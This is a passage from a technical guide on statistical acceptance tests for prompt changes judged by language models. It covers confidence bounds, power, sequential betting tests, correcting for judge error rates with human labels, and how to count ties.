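*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula with *z* = 1.96, the value for an interval with both an upper and a lower end. An acceptance rule needs only the lower end, so 1.645 is enough for a 5% error rate. The guide recommends Wilson's formula over the simpler Wald interval, which puts p̂ in place of *p* under the square root and is unreliable near 0 and 1. If a candidate wins 20 comparisons out of 20, the Wald margin is zero, so the lower bound is 1, which would mean that the candidate never loses, whereas Wilson's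 lower bound with *z* = 1.645 is 0.88.

The exact binomial bound doesn't rely on the normal approximation. It is the value of *p* at which the chance of doing at least as well as the observed result is 5%. This gives 0.493 for the first candidate and 0.519 for the second. The shop can reach the same verdicts without solving for *p*, by checking whether a fair coin would do as well more than 5% of the time. A coin gives 58 or more heads in 100 tosses 6.7% of the time, so the first candidate fails, and 116 or more in 200 tosses 1.4% of the time, so the second passes. *SAGE* applies this test to its discordant items. Eight wins and no losses passes, since a coin would do that with probability 1/256, while five wins and three losses fails, since a coin does at least that well 36% of the time.

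| Items | Wins needed, Wilson | Wins needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 32 |
| 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 200 | 112 | 113 |
| 500 | 269 | 269 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 527 |

The Wilson column comes from requiring more than *n*/2 + 0.82√*n* wins. Where the columns differ, the Wilson threshold accepts slightly more than 5% of candidates that are only as good as the current best (about 6% with 50 items), and the exact threshold accepts slightly less than 5%.

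The *n* in these formulas is the number of usable verdicts, which can be much smaller than the number of items. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports six Wilson intervals for judged win rates on 100 pairs, one of which included 0.5. On a separate set of psychotherapy conversations in the same paper, the judge returned no readable verdict for about 70% of the pairs. If the judge failed at the same rate on 100 of the shop's messages, 30 verdicts would remain and the candidate would need to win 20 of them, or 67%.

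### How many items the shop needs

A lower bound above one half protects the shop from accepting a candidate that was merely lucky. It does nothing to stop the rejection of a good one. The chance that a truly better candidate passes is the power of the test, and for a true win rate *p* the number of items that gives 80% power at the 5% level is

*n* = [(1.645 × ½ + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − ½)]²

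| True win rate | Items for 80% power | Chance of passing with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | about 3,860 | 14% |
| 0.55 | about 616 | 41% |
| 0.58 | about 240 | 73% |
| 0.60 | about 153 | 89% |
| 0.65 | about 67 | over 99% |

Halving the win rate's margin above one half roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. With 200 messages, the shop will catch most candidates that win 60% of the time and miss most of those that win 55%. A loop that finds only small improvements could therefore run for many rounds and accept almost no candidates, even if many of them were better than the current best.

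Judging each pair in both orders doesn't double *n*. Suppose the shop has 100 messages, judges each in both orders and counts 116 wins in 200 verdicts. If the judge always gives the same verdict in both orders, the second 100 verdicts repeat the first 100, and the result is 58 wins in 100. If the two verdicts on a message have a correlation of ρ, the 200 verdicts carry as much information as 200/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, a shop that treats all 200 as independent will accept an equally good candidate about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

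Using one average per message avoids this error. *SCOPE* (2026) likewise aligns the judge's two answers and averages them into a single preference for the pair. Sood (2026) gives an extreme example of double counting in *From Scores to Signs*. Comparing 480 scored responses with one another yields 111,400 usable pairs, and Sood warns that a binomial interval based on the number of pairs would greatly exaggerate the precision, because each response appears in hundreds of them.

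### The matching bounds for scores

For absolute scores, the lower bound is the mean minus a multiple of its standard error. Let *s*_B be the standard deviation of the candidate's scores across items and *s*_D that of the paired score differences:

L(S(B)) = S(B) − 1.645 × *s*_B/√*n*

L(D) = D − 1.645 × *s*_D/√*n*

With fewer than about 30 items, a somewhat larger multiplier from the *t*-distribution should replace 1.645. The first formula applies to a fixed bar with a margin. If the candidate's 200 scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin is 0.17, so the candidate must average about 7.67 for the shop to be confident that the candidate's true mean is above a bar of 7.5. The second formula is rule (c), which the shop's first candidate narrowly passed.

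For 80% power, a test on paired score differences needs *n* = 6.18 × (*s*_D/D)² items, where D is now the true difference. With a true difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, that is about 396 items. If the differences are Gaussian and the judge's direct verdicts depend only on their sign, this candidate would win 55% of comparisons, and the win-rate test would need 616 items. The ratio of the two sample sizes, 64%, is the efficiency of a bare verdict relative to a score difference.

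### Stopping early with a betting test

All of these bounds assume that the shop fixes the number of messages in advance. It will want to check sooner, since every comparison uses judge calls and a very good candidate may be obvious after 30 messages. If the shop recalculates its 95% bound after every 40 messages and accepts as soon as the bound is above one half, an equal candidate will pass roughly 13% of the time over 200 messages. If the shop had endless messages and checked after each one, an equal candidate would be certain to pass eventually. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) states that tests for a fixed sample are valid only at sizes chosen beforehand.

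ZayxShawn's acceptance test avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings in a game. The game works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. On each discordant item, stake a fraction λ of the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. Ties leave it unchanged.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated error rate. For α = 0.05, the target is 20.
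4. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

The shop may stop whenever it likes because a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever raising the wealth to 20. Such a candidate wins each discordant item with a probability of at most one half, whatever happened before, so the expected multiplier is at most ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1. The average wealth over many repetitions of the test therefore can't rise above its starting value of 1, and no stopping rule can change that. If a share *q* of the repetitions reach 20 and stop there, they contribute at least 20*q* to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero because wealth never becomes negative. So 20*q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 5%.

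This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of *ever* reaching the target, so it holds whenever the shop looks at the results. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests hundreds of candidates can still accept some bad ones.

With a stake of one half, eight straight wins are enough, since seven bring the wealth to 1.5⁷ = 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6. A single loss halves the wealth and raises the requirement to ten wins, and three losses raise it to 13. The exact binomial test would accept after five wins out of five, which a fair coin produces 3.1% of the time, but only if the shop had decided on five discordant items beforehand. The betting test needs three more wins because it lets the shop stop at any time.

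However, a stake of 0.5 is a poor choice for small improvements. The multipliers 1 + λ and 1 − λ are the likelihood ratios for a true win rate of (1 + λ)/2 against one half, so the test is in effect the acceptance half of the sequential test that Stockfish uses. A stake of 0.5 therefore amounts to betting that the candidate wins 75% of discordant items. When the true rate is well below 75%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the candidate is better, because the losses together reduce it by more than the wins increase it.

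The table shows roughly how many discordant items it takes for the wealth to reach 20, calculated as ln 20 divided by the wealth's average log growth per item.

| True win rate | Stake 0.1 | Stake 0.25 | Stake 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 600 | shrinks | shrinks |
| 0.60 | 200 | 160 | shrinks |
| 0.70 | 85 | 43 | 39 |
| 0.80 | 54 | 25 | 16 |

With a stake of 0.5, the break-even win rate is 63%. A candidate with a true rate of 60% has at most a 49% chance of ever being accepted, however many items the shop uses, and one with a rate of 55% has at most a 16% chance. The second candidate from the start of this section would end its 200 comparisons with a wealth of about 0.00001. ZayxShawn's main experiment didn't expose this weakness because its real improvement raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses a stake of 0.25,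 which suits moderate gains better, to compare a larger language model with a smaller one.

The ideal stake is 2*p* − 1, but the shop doesn't know *p*. It can adjust the stake as results come in, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the item it applies to. Most such betting strategies estimate the growth rate from past results, and *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* reports more power from regularising that estimate. Alternatively, the shop can divide its initial wealth among many stakes and add up the winnings. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, average over bet sizes in this way and prove that the total grows almost as fast as it would with the best single multiple of their base bet.

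However, a test that allows early stopping is less powerful when all 200 messages are used. With 116 wins in 200, the best stake in hindsight is 0.16, which ends with a wealth of 13. Spreading the money evenly over all stakes from 0 to 1 ends with about 2.3. Neither reaches 20, although this candidate comfortably passes the fixed-sample bound. The betting test is therefore the better choice when some candidates are far better than the incumbent and the shop can accept them after 20 or 30 messages. The fixed-sample bound is better if the shop always intends to use all 200.

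The same game works for scores, and *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes the version for any quantity with known limits. Two scores from 1 to 10 differ by at most 9, so the shop can multiply its wealth by 1 + λ × (difference/9) on each message. With a mean difference of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1.6 and λ at 0.5, the wealth would take about 420 messages to reach 20. Unlike the bounds in the previous part, this test doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

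### When one half is the wrong neutral point

Each method so far asks whether the judge prefers the candidate more than half of the time. What the shop wants to know is whether the candidate's replies are better more than half of the time. Call that true share θ, and let *s* and *f* describe the judge:

- *s* is the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's reply when it is truly better.
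- *f* is the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's reply when it is truly worse.

The judged win rate is then

*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ

If better and worse replies are equally common, θ is ½ and the judged win rate is (*s* + *f*)/2. With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.25, that is 0.55. A candidate with 116 wins in 200 has a lower bound of 0.522, which is below 0.55, so the shop should reject it. Solving the equation for θ leads to the same decision. The best estimate of θ is (0.58 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.55, but its lower bound is (0.522 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.45, which is below ½. Even if the shop knew *s* and *f* exactly, it would have to require 122 wins in 200 instead of 112.

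If the shop keeps one half as the required win rate, an evenly matched candidate passes 41% of the time with 200 messages and 80% of the time with 616.

The neutral point shifts away from one half when the judge's accuracy depends on which reply is better. The judge in the example is right 85% of the time when the candidate is better but only 75% of the time when the incumbent is. If it were right 85% of the time in both cases, *f* would be 0.15 and the neutral point would be exactly one half. A candidate that writes in a style the judge likes would produce this difference in accuracy, and order balancing wouldn't remove it.

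Symmetric errors still make the test weaker, because they multiply any true edge by *s* − *f*. In a study of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters on 68.3% of 39,716 comparisons. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a candidate that people prefer 60% of the time would win only about 53.7% of the judged comparisons. The number of items needed for 80% power would rise from 153 to about 1,150.

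*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same conversion for safety certification, which aims to show that a model's true failure rate is below some limit *a*. The judged failure rate must then be below *f* + (*s* − *f*)*a*, and setting *a* to one half gives the neutral point above.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far real judges' neutral points lie from one half. It compares two judges with human votes on three pairs of models, with Claude Opus 4 as the first model in each pair. The last column shows the neutral points implied by the judges' error rates.

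| Opponent of Claude Opus 4 | Judge | *s* | *f* | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

These figures are very rough, because each rests on only 41 to 49 human votes, which gives the neutral point a standard error of about seven points. The figure for GPT-5.2 on Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost certainly wrong. People preferred Claude 49.6% of the time, so the rates for GPT-5.2 imply a judged win rate of about 59%. But over 1,000 random splits of the data, the uncorrected interval from GPT-5.2 nearly always contained the true rate, which would be impossible with a bias of nine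 points. For GPT-4o mini on the same pair, and for both judges on the Qwen pair, the uncorrected interval never contained the true rate. So large shifts do occur, but 40 or 50 labels are too few to measure them.

### Estimating the judge's error rates from human labels

To estimate *s* and *f*, the shop draws a random sample of its messages and has people pick the better of the two replies to each, without seeing the judge's verdict. Suppose they pick the candidate's reply on *m*₁ messages and the incumbent's on *m*₀. The estimate of *s* is the share of the *m*₁ messages on which the judge also picked the candidate's reply, and the estimate of *f* is the share of the *m*₀ messages on which the judge picked the candidate's reply.

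The labeled sample must be random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates measured on a convenient validation set will make the correction wrong if the judge errs more often on some kinds of content than on others. A shop that labels only short, easy messages would overestimate its judge's accuracy on long, angry ones. Feng and colleagues add that the shop shouldn't use the same labels to choose its judge, since the measured accuracy of the judge that looks best on them is probably a little too high by chance.

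The estimates have sampling errors of their own, and these belong in the margin. Write *c* for the estimated neutral point, (*s* + *f*)/2. With Feng and colleagues' formula turned round to suit an improvement test, the shop accepts the candidate when

p̂ > *c* + 1.645 × √[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)/(4*m*₁) + *f*(1 − *f*)/(4*m*₀)]

The first term under the root shrinks as the judge compares more replies. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

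| Human labels, split evenly | Wins needed in 200 | Win rate needed with unlimited judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *f* known exactly | 122 | 55% |
| 400 | 124 | 58% |
| 100 | 128 | 62% |
| 40 | 134 | 65% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the same sources of error into an interval for θ itself. In a simulation with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, this 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. The paper also suggests labelling 10 items of each kind first, then mostly the kind where the judge errs more. With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.25, however, this would reduce the variance of the neutral point by only about 1%.

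If a shop has paid for 100 human labels, counting the candidate's wins in them is a stronger test than using them to correct the judge. The labels show directly how often people prefer the candidate's replies, and 59 wins in 100 would be enough to accept it. With the corrected judge, even with unlimited messages, the candidate would need a judged win rate of 61.5%, which corresponds to a true share of 61%. Measured by variance, using the 100 labels to estimate *s* and *f* is only as informative as counting wins in about 57 labels.

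Feng et al. and Lee et al. both derive when the judge helps. If the pair is evenly matched and the judge's error rates are equal in both directions, the judge must be right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee et al. tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where they suggest that an easier task can make the same judge more accurate.

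Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the human win rate and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which messages people happened to label:

estimate = human win rate on labelled items + *k* × (judged win rate on the other items − judged win rate on labelled items)

If the judge's verdicts are informative, *k* is large and the adjustment removes much of the noise. If they are worthless, the best *k* is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. With the example's judge and unlimited messages, 100 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 157 human labels alone. In simulations with judges biased by up to 0.3 standard deviations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests corrected this way had error rates near the intended 5%.

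The gain is smaller with a weak judge. On Chen and colleagues' three pairs, the tuned version of this method gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the correction through *s* and *f*. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judge seems to have added no precision.

Human labelers also sometimes pick the worse reply, so the estimates of *s* and *f* describe the judge's agreement with them rather than its accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the human error rates are known and, for a given true answer, the judge's errors are independent of the humans'. The errors would not be independent if the same confident tone misled both the judge and the humans.

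### Why the estimates age

Estimating *s* and *f* has drawbacks, but the shop might be able to reuse the estimates. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on the replies under test, so each candidate requires a new batch. If *s* and *f* stay the same, 100 labels could be enough for dozens of candidates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the true share θ differs between the labelled sample and the new test, as it will from one candidate to the next, as long as the judge's error rates don't change.

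This is an advantage over methods that learn the reverse, which is how likely a reply is to be truly better given the judge's verdict. Sood fits such a curve, which converts the gap between two scores, or a direct preference score, into a probability of winning. The curve can use the size of the gap as well as its sign, but it depends on θ. With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.25, a reply the judge prefers is truly better 77% of the time when θ is 0.5, but only 59% of the time when θ is 0.3. A curve fitted to a good candidate would therefore overestimate a bad candidate's win rate. Sood also notes that an interval is too narrow if it treats the fitted curve as exact.

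Reusing an estimate of the neutral point is a statistical problem even when nothing changes. With 100 labels, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the first sample puts the neutral point at 0.51 when it is really 0.55, every later candidate benefits from the same error, and the 5% limit no longer holds for them as a group.

The error rates change with the text being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known solutions. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much better at marking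 Qwen's answers (*s* − *f* = 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). Because the correction divides by *s* − *f*, a small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own.

Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model restored the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points. On mathematics, where the two models were practically equal and the judge's quality didn't differ detectably between them, the shared correction still produced a nine-point deficit with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model and the difference between the two values, but only as warning signs, because a small difference doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe.

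Fiedler's judges marked single answers as right or wrong, and the two models came from different companies. Successive prompts for one model are much more alike, so *s* and *f* probably change less from one round to the next. But a loop keeps the changes that the judge prefers, and these can add up over many rounds. Suppose *f* rises from 0.25 to 0.35 because later candidates have all adopted a tone that the judge mistakes for quality. The neutral point then rises from 0.55 to 0.60. If the loop still requires 122 wins in 200, a threshold based on the old neutral point, it will accept an evenly matched candidate about 41% of the time.

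The shop could try to predict the drift. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) evaluates a new model that no person has yet compared with another. It uses past comparisons to estimate how each judge's preferences differ from people's depending on features such as length and formatting, then applies those estimates to the new model's responses. This should help with a candidate whose replies are simply longer, but not with one whose replies appeal to the judge in a new way that the recorded features don't capture.

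The safer course is to collect new labels for each important decision and stop as soon as they are conclusive. Zhou and colleagues' method does this by combining human labels with the betting test. The judge first predicts the outcome on every item, from +1 if only the new version is right to −1 if only the old one is. People then label one item at a time, chosen at random with known probabilities. Each label gives an estimate of the true difference:

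estimate = average prediction + (human label − prediction) / relative chance of choosing that item

This equals the true difference on average, however bad the judge is, so the stakes depend on the human labels and a poor judge only slows the test. The method can also require the improvement to exceed a tolerance, and can declare a change harmful or negligible.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the standard method of sending people mostly the items on which the judge is unsure needed 6.5 times as many labels as their own design. In the hardest case, it needed more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate judge to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. This happens because the formula divides the judge's error by the chance of choosing the item for labelling. If the judge is almost sure of +1 and the label is −1, the error is nearly 2, and dividing it by a tiny chance produces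 a very large loss. Wealth may never become negative, so every stake has to be small enough that this loss would not make it negative, even if the loss never happens. Zhou and colleagues' design therefore makes each item's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

With Claude Opus 5.5 as judge on multiple-choice questions, random labelling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as this method. The shop can't expect as large a reduction in labels, because when one version got a question right and the other got it wrong, that judge picked the right one about 98% of the time. Judges agree with people about which reply is better far less often. In the simulations where every item could differ between versions, as any two written replies do, the method needed 128 to 1,535 human labels per decision. It needed the most when the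 judge was least accurate and the improvement barely exceeded the tolerance. Few shops could pay for that many labels in every round, but they may be worthwhile for a prompt that is about to go live.

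## How should ties be counted?

A candidate often differs from the incumbent by a single instruction, so many of their replies are nearly identical and the judge can't tell which is better. Suppose the shop tests a new prompt on its 200 messages and records 60 wins, 40 losses and 100 ties. Whether the prompt passes depends on how the shop counts the ties, and the best way to count them depends partly on what caused them.

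### Three kinds of tie

In absolute scoring, a tie is a pair of equal scores, such as two 8s. The replies may be equally good, or one may be better by less than a full step of the scale. Rule (c) needs no special treatment for these ties, because a difference of zero goes into the mean like any other. Ties matter more when the shop converts scores into wins and losses.

In pairwise judging, the prompt may let the judge declare a tie. How often the judge does so depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the replies.

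Judging each pair in both orders can also produce a split verdict, in which the judge picks whichever reply comes first both times and each version gets one win. With a strong position bias, this can happen even when one reply is noticeably better.

Evaluations often merge these cases. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models in Lao, averages the verdicts from both orders and counts a tie as half a win for each side. It also records a tie when the judge's answer is still unreadable after a second attempt. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) also judges in both orders and counts ties as half a win for each side. But an unreadable answer is missing data. If the judge failed on 70% of the shop's messages and the shop recorded those failures as ties, two very different prompts would look closely matched.

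### Four ways to count the same result

The shop can drop the ties, count each as half a win, give them to the incumbent, or make the judge choose a winner. The table applies each treatment to the example and also shows a common mistake in counting ties as half wins.

| Treatment | Win rate | 95% lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.518 | Accept |
| Half a win each, correct variance | 110/200 = 0.55 | 0.509 | Accept |
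| Half a win each, treated as coin flips | 110/200 = 0.55 | 0.492 | Reject |
| Give the ties to the incumbent | 60/200 = 0.30 | 0.250 | Reject |
| Force a choice, if the judge then picks at random | about 0.55 | about 0.492 | Usually reject |

Let *w*, *l* and *t* be the true shares of wins, losses and ties. The four treatments estimate different quantities:

- dropping: *w*/(*w* + *l*)
- half credit: *w* + *t*/2, which equals ½ + (*w* − *l*)/2
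- ties to the incumbent: *w*
- forced choice: *w* + *at*, where *a* is the share of ties that the judge awards to the candidate when it has to choose

The first two are above one half under exactly the same condition, that wins outnumber losses. As tests of whether the candidate is better, they should therefore agree, and they do if the shop calculates the variance correctly. A half is in the middle of the range, so a tie adds less spread than a win or a loss. The variance per item is

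[*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²]/4 = (0.5 − 0.01)/4 = 0.1225

This gives a standard error of √(0.1225/200) = 0.0247 and a lower bound of 0.55 − 1.645 × 0.0247 = 0.509.

The formula for a win rate applies only when every item is a win or a loss, so entering 110 wins out of 200 gives a variance of 0.2475, twice the correct value. With 100 ties, a candidate would then need to win 62 of the other 100 comparisons instead of 59. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% on those comparisons would pass 38% of the time instead of 62%. When the shop judges each message in both orders, a message can also score a quarter or three-quarters, and the sample variance of the messages' average scores gives the right margin.

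The same issue affects a comparison in Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which uses human votes from Chatbot Arena. At the tenth percentile of model pairs, ranked by how far the win rate was from 50%, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half credit and 9.3 with ties counted against one model. Lee calculates that detecting these margins with 90% power takes 186, 300 and 385 votes. But Lee uses the same formula for all three, although half credit has a smaller variance. With the correct variance, half credit needs about 235 votes. Dropping ties needs about the same total when a fifth of votes are ties, because the 186 votes it requires must all be decisive.

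Giving ties to the incumbent makes the test almost impossible to pass when ties are common. In the example, the candidate would fail even if it won all 100 of the other comparisons. The lower confidence bound already makes a new version prove itself, which is the usual reason for counting ties this way. If replacing a prompt takes extra work, such as getting a manager to approve it, the shop can require a half-credit win rate of, say, 53%. The share *w* is still worth reporting because it shows how often the judge preferred the candidate's reply.

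Forcing the judge to choose helps only if it can tell which of two nearly equal replies is better. If it picks at random, the extra verdicts add only noise, and the candidate in the example passes only about four times in ten, although it passes on the same evidence when ties are dropped.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls half credit a heuristic and describes an alternative, the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability. The model is useful for ranking many versions at once. With only two, it estimates their relative strength as the ratio of wins to losses, the same result as dropping the ties.

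### When the number of ties matters

Dropping ties hides how many replies the candidate changes. Suppose another candidate gets 16 wins, 4 losses and 180 ties. With ties dropped, its win rate is 80% and the lower bound is 0.62. With half credit, its win rate is 53% and the lower bound is 0.512. The candidate passes either way, but it improves only a net 12 replies out of 200. If the shop required a lower bound above 0.55 to change the prompt, the candidate would pass with ties dropped but fail with half credit.

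Medical statisticians also disagree about how to count ties. Some heart trials compare every treated patient with every untreated one, count who did better in each pair, and report the "win ratio", which is wins divided by losses. In *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) describe a trial in which more than three-quarters of the pairs tied. The win ratio was 1.25, but the share of wins exceeded the share of losses by only 1.9 percentage points. They recommend reporting both figures.

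Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, prefer to give each side half of the ties before dividing wins by losses, which produces the "win odds". In a trial of a heart valve repair, this lowered the ratio from 1.48 to 1.28, and they conclude that ignoring ties greatly overstates the effect. Pocock and colleagues reply that the win odds lack insight. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* gives formulas that calculate all these measures from the shares of wins, losses and ties, so a team that records all three can calculate any of the measures later.

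Ajufo and colleagues also note that ties are evidence when the aim is to show that a treatment is no worse. Suppose a new prompt is half as long and cheaper to run, and the shop will accept it if the lower credible bound on its win rate is above 45%. It gets 20 wins, 20 losses and 160 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a lower bound of 47.4%, so the prompt passes. Dropping the ties leaves only 40 items and lowers the bound to 37.4%, so it fails. The shop should keep ties in this kind of test because they are the best evidence that customers would notice no difference.

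How often ties occur also depends on the questions. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) studied three sets of human votes on pairs of models, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, and ignoring them when updating the models' ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. That is a reason to drop draws from a leaderboard, but it doesn't apply to the shop, because easy messages are part of its work and a tie on one correctly shows that the new prompt makes no difference there. The shop's test set should, however, contain about the same proportion of easy messages as its real mail, or the half-credit win rate will be too close to one half or too far from it.

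The shop should expect many ties, because the win rate between a candidate and the current best is usually within 10 points of even. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 21.1% among model pairs that close, compared with 11.4% across all pairs.

### When equal scores hide real differences

Some ties occur because the judge's scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers.

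GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so they differed on at least three-quarters of the pairs the judge tied. Landesberg measured the consequences with "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, recovered 21.0%. It found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

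Replacing scores with direct comparison on the 7,000 matched pairs cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When they picked a winner, the two methods agreed with the reference at fairly similar rates, 75.2% for scores and 81.1% for comparisons, so most of the gain came from resolving ties. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these easy cases raised the overall recovery figures.

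The advantage disappeared in a stricter test. For each prompt, the judge either scored all four answers or compared all six pairs. Landesberg also simulated a version with only four comparisons, to match the number of scores.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scoring | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

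The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as scoring and still did worse with both judges. The samples are small, and the figures depend a lot on the test: GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here, compared with 21.0% in the main experiment. An acceptance decision involves only two versions, so the matched-pair result is the closer parallel. But the stricter test shows that resolving ties doesn't guarantee a better choice.

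Equal scores are also less of a problem for the shop than for Landesberg's judge, which had to choose an answer for each prompt separately and chose at random when two scores tied. The shop makes one choice after averaging 200 differences, so a few messages with different scores can decide the result even if most of the others tie.

### When the judge finds differences that aren't there

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the opposite case, where a tie is the correct answer. They wrote 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and generated replies that followed all three. They then rewrote the replies in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without breaking any instruction. Four open-weight judges had to assess only whether the replies followed the instructions, either by scoring each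 reply from 1 to 7 or by comparing the two versions, with a tie allowed.

| Judge | Ties, absolute scores | Ties, pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Absolute scoring can easily produce ties, since a judge that gave every reply a 7 would tie every time. The judges did distinguish between replies, because in a separate test the two larger ones usually gave lower scores to replies that broke instructions. The pairwise tie rates may also be a little low, because Tripathi and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie only if the judge chose the tie option after they had combined both orders. A preference that flipped with the order wouldn't necessarily count. Even so, the judges picked a winner in more than nine out of ten pairwise comparisons after being told to ignore style.

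Both findings can hold because the two experiments used different pairs. In Landesberg's data most pairs differed in quality, so breaking a tie usually revealed a real difference. In Tripathi and colleagues' data no pair differed on the criterion, so every broken tie was a mistake. The pairwise tie rate was about the same in both, at 3.9% in the first and 2.4% to 7.3% in the second, so you can't tell from a low tie rate whether the judge is detecting real differences or inventing them.

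The shop's 100 ties probably include both kinds. Suppose the two replies are equally good on 50 of those messages, the candidate's is slightly better on 30, and the incumbent's is slightly better on 20. The shop now makes the judge pick a winner for each. If the judge is right two-thirds of the time on the small differences and picks at random on the equal pairs, the candidate gains about 52 wins, for a total of about 112, which is the number it needs. If a bias toward the candidate's tone gives it 65% of the equal pairs instead, the total is about 119 and the lower bound rises to 0.537. Compared with random picks on all 100 ties, the real differences add fewer than two wins and the tone bias adds seven or eight.

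Telling the judge to ignore style can create the opposite error. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one carried decoration such as source labels or citation markers. On one set of pairs with identical content, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time when told only to pick the better one. They then made the instructions stricter in four steps, up to one that required a tie unless the difference was clear-cut.

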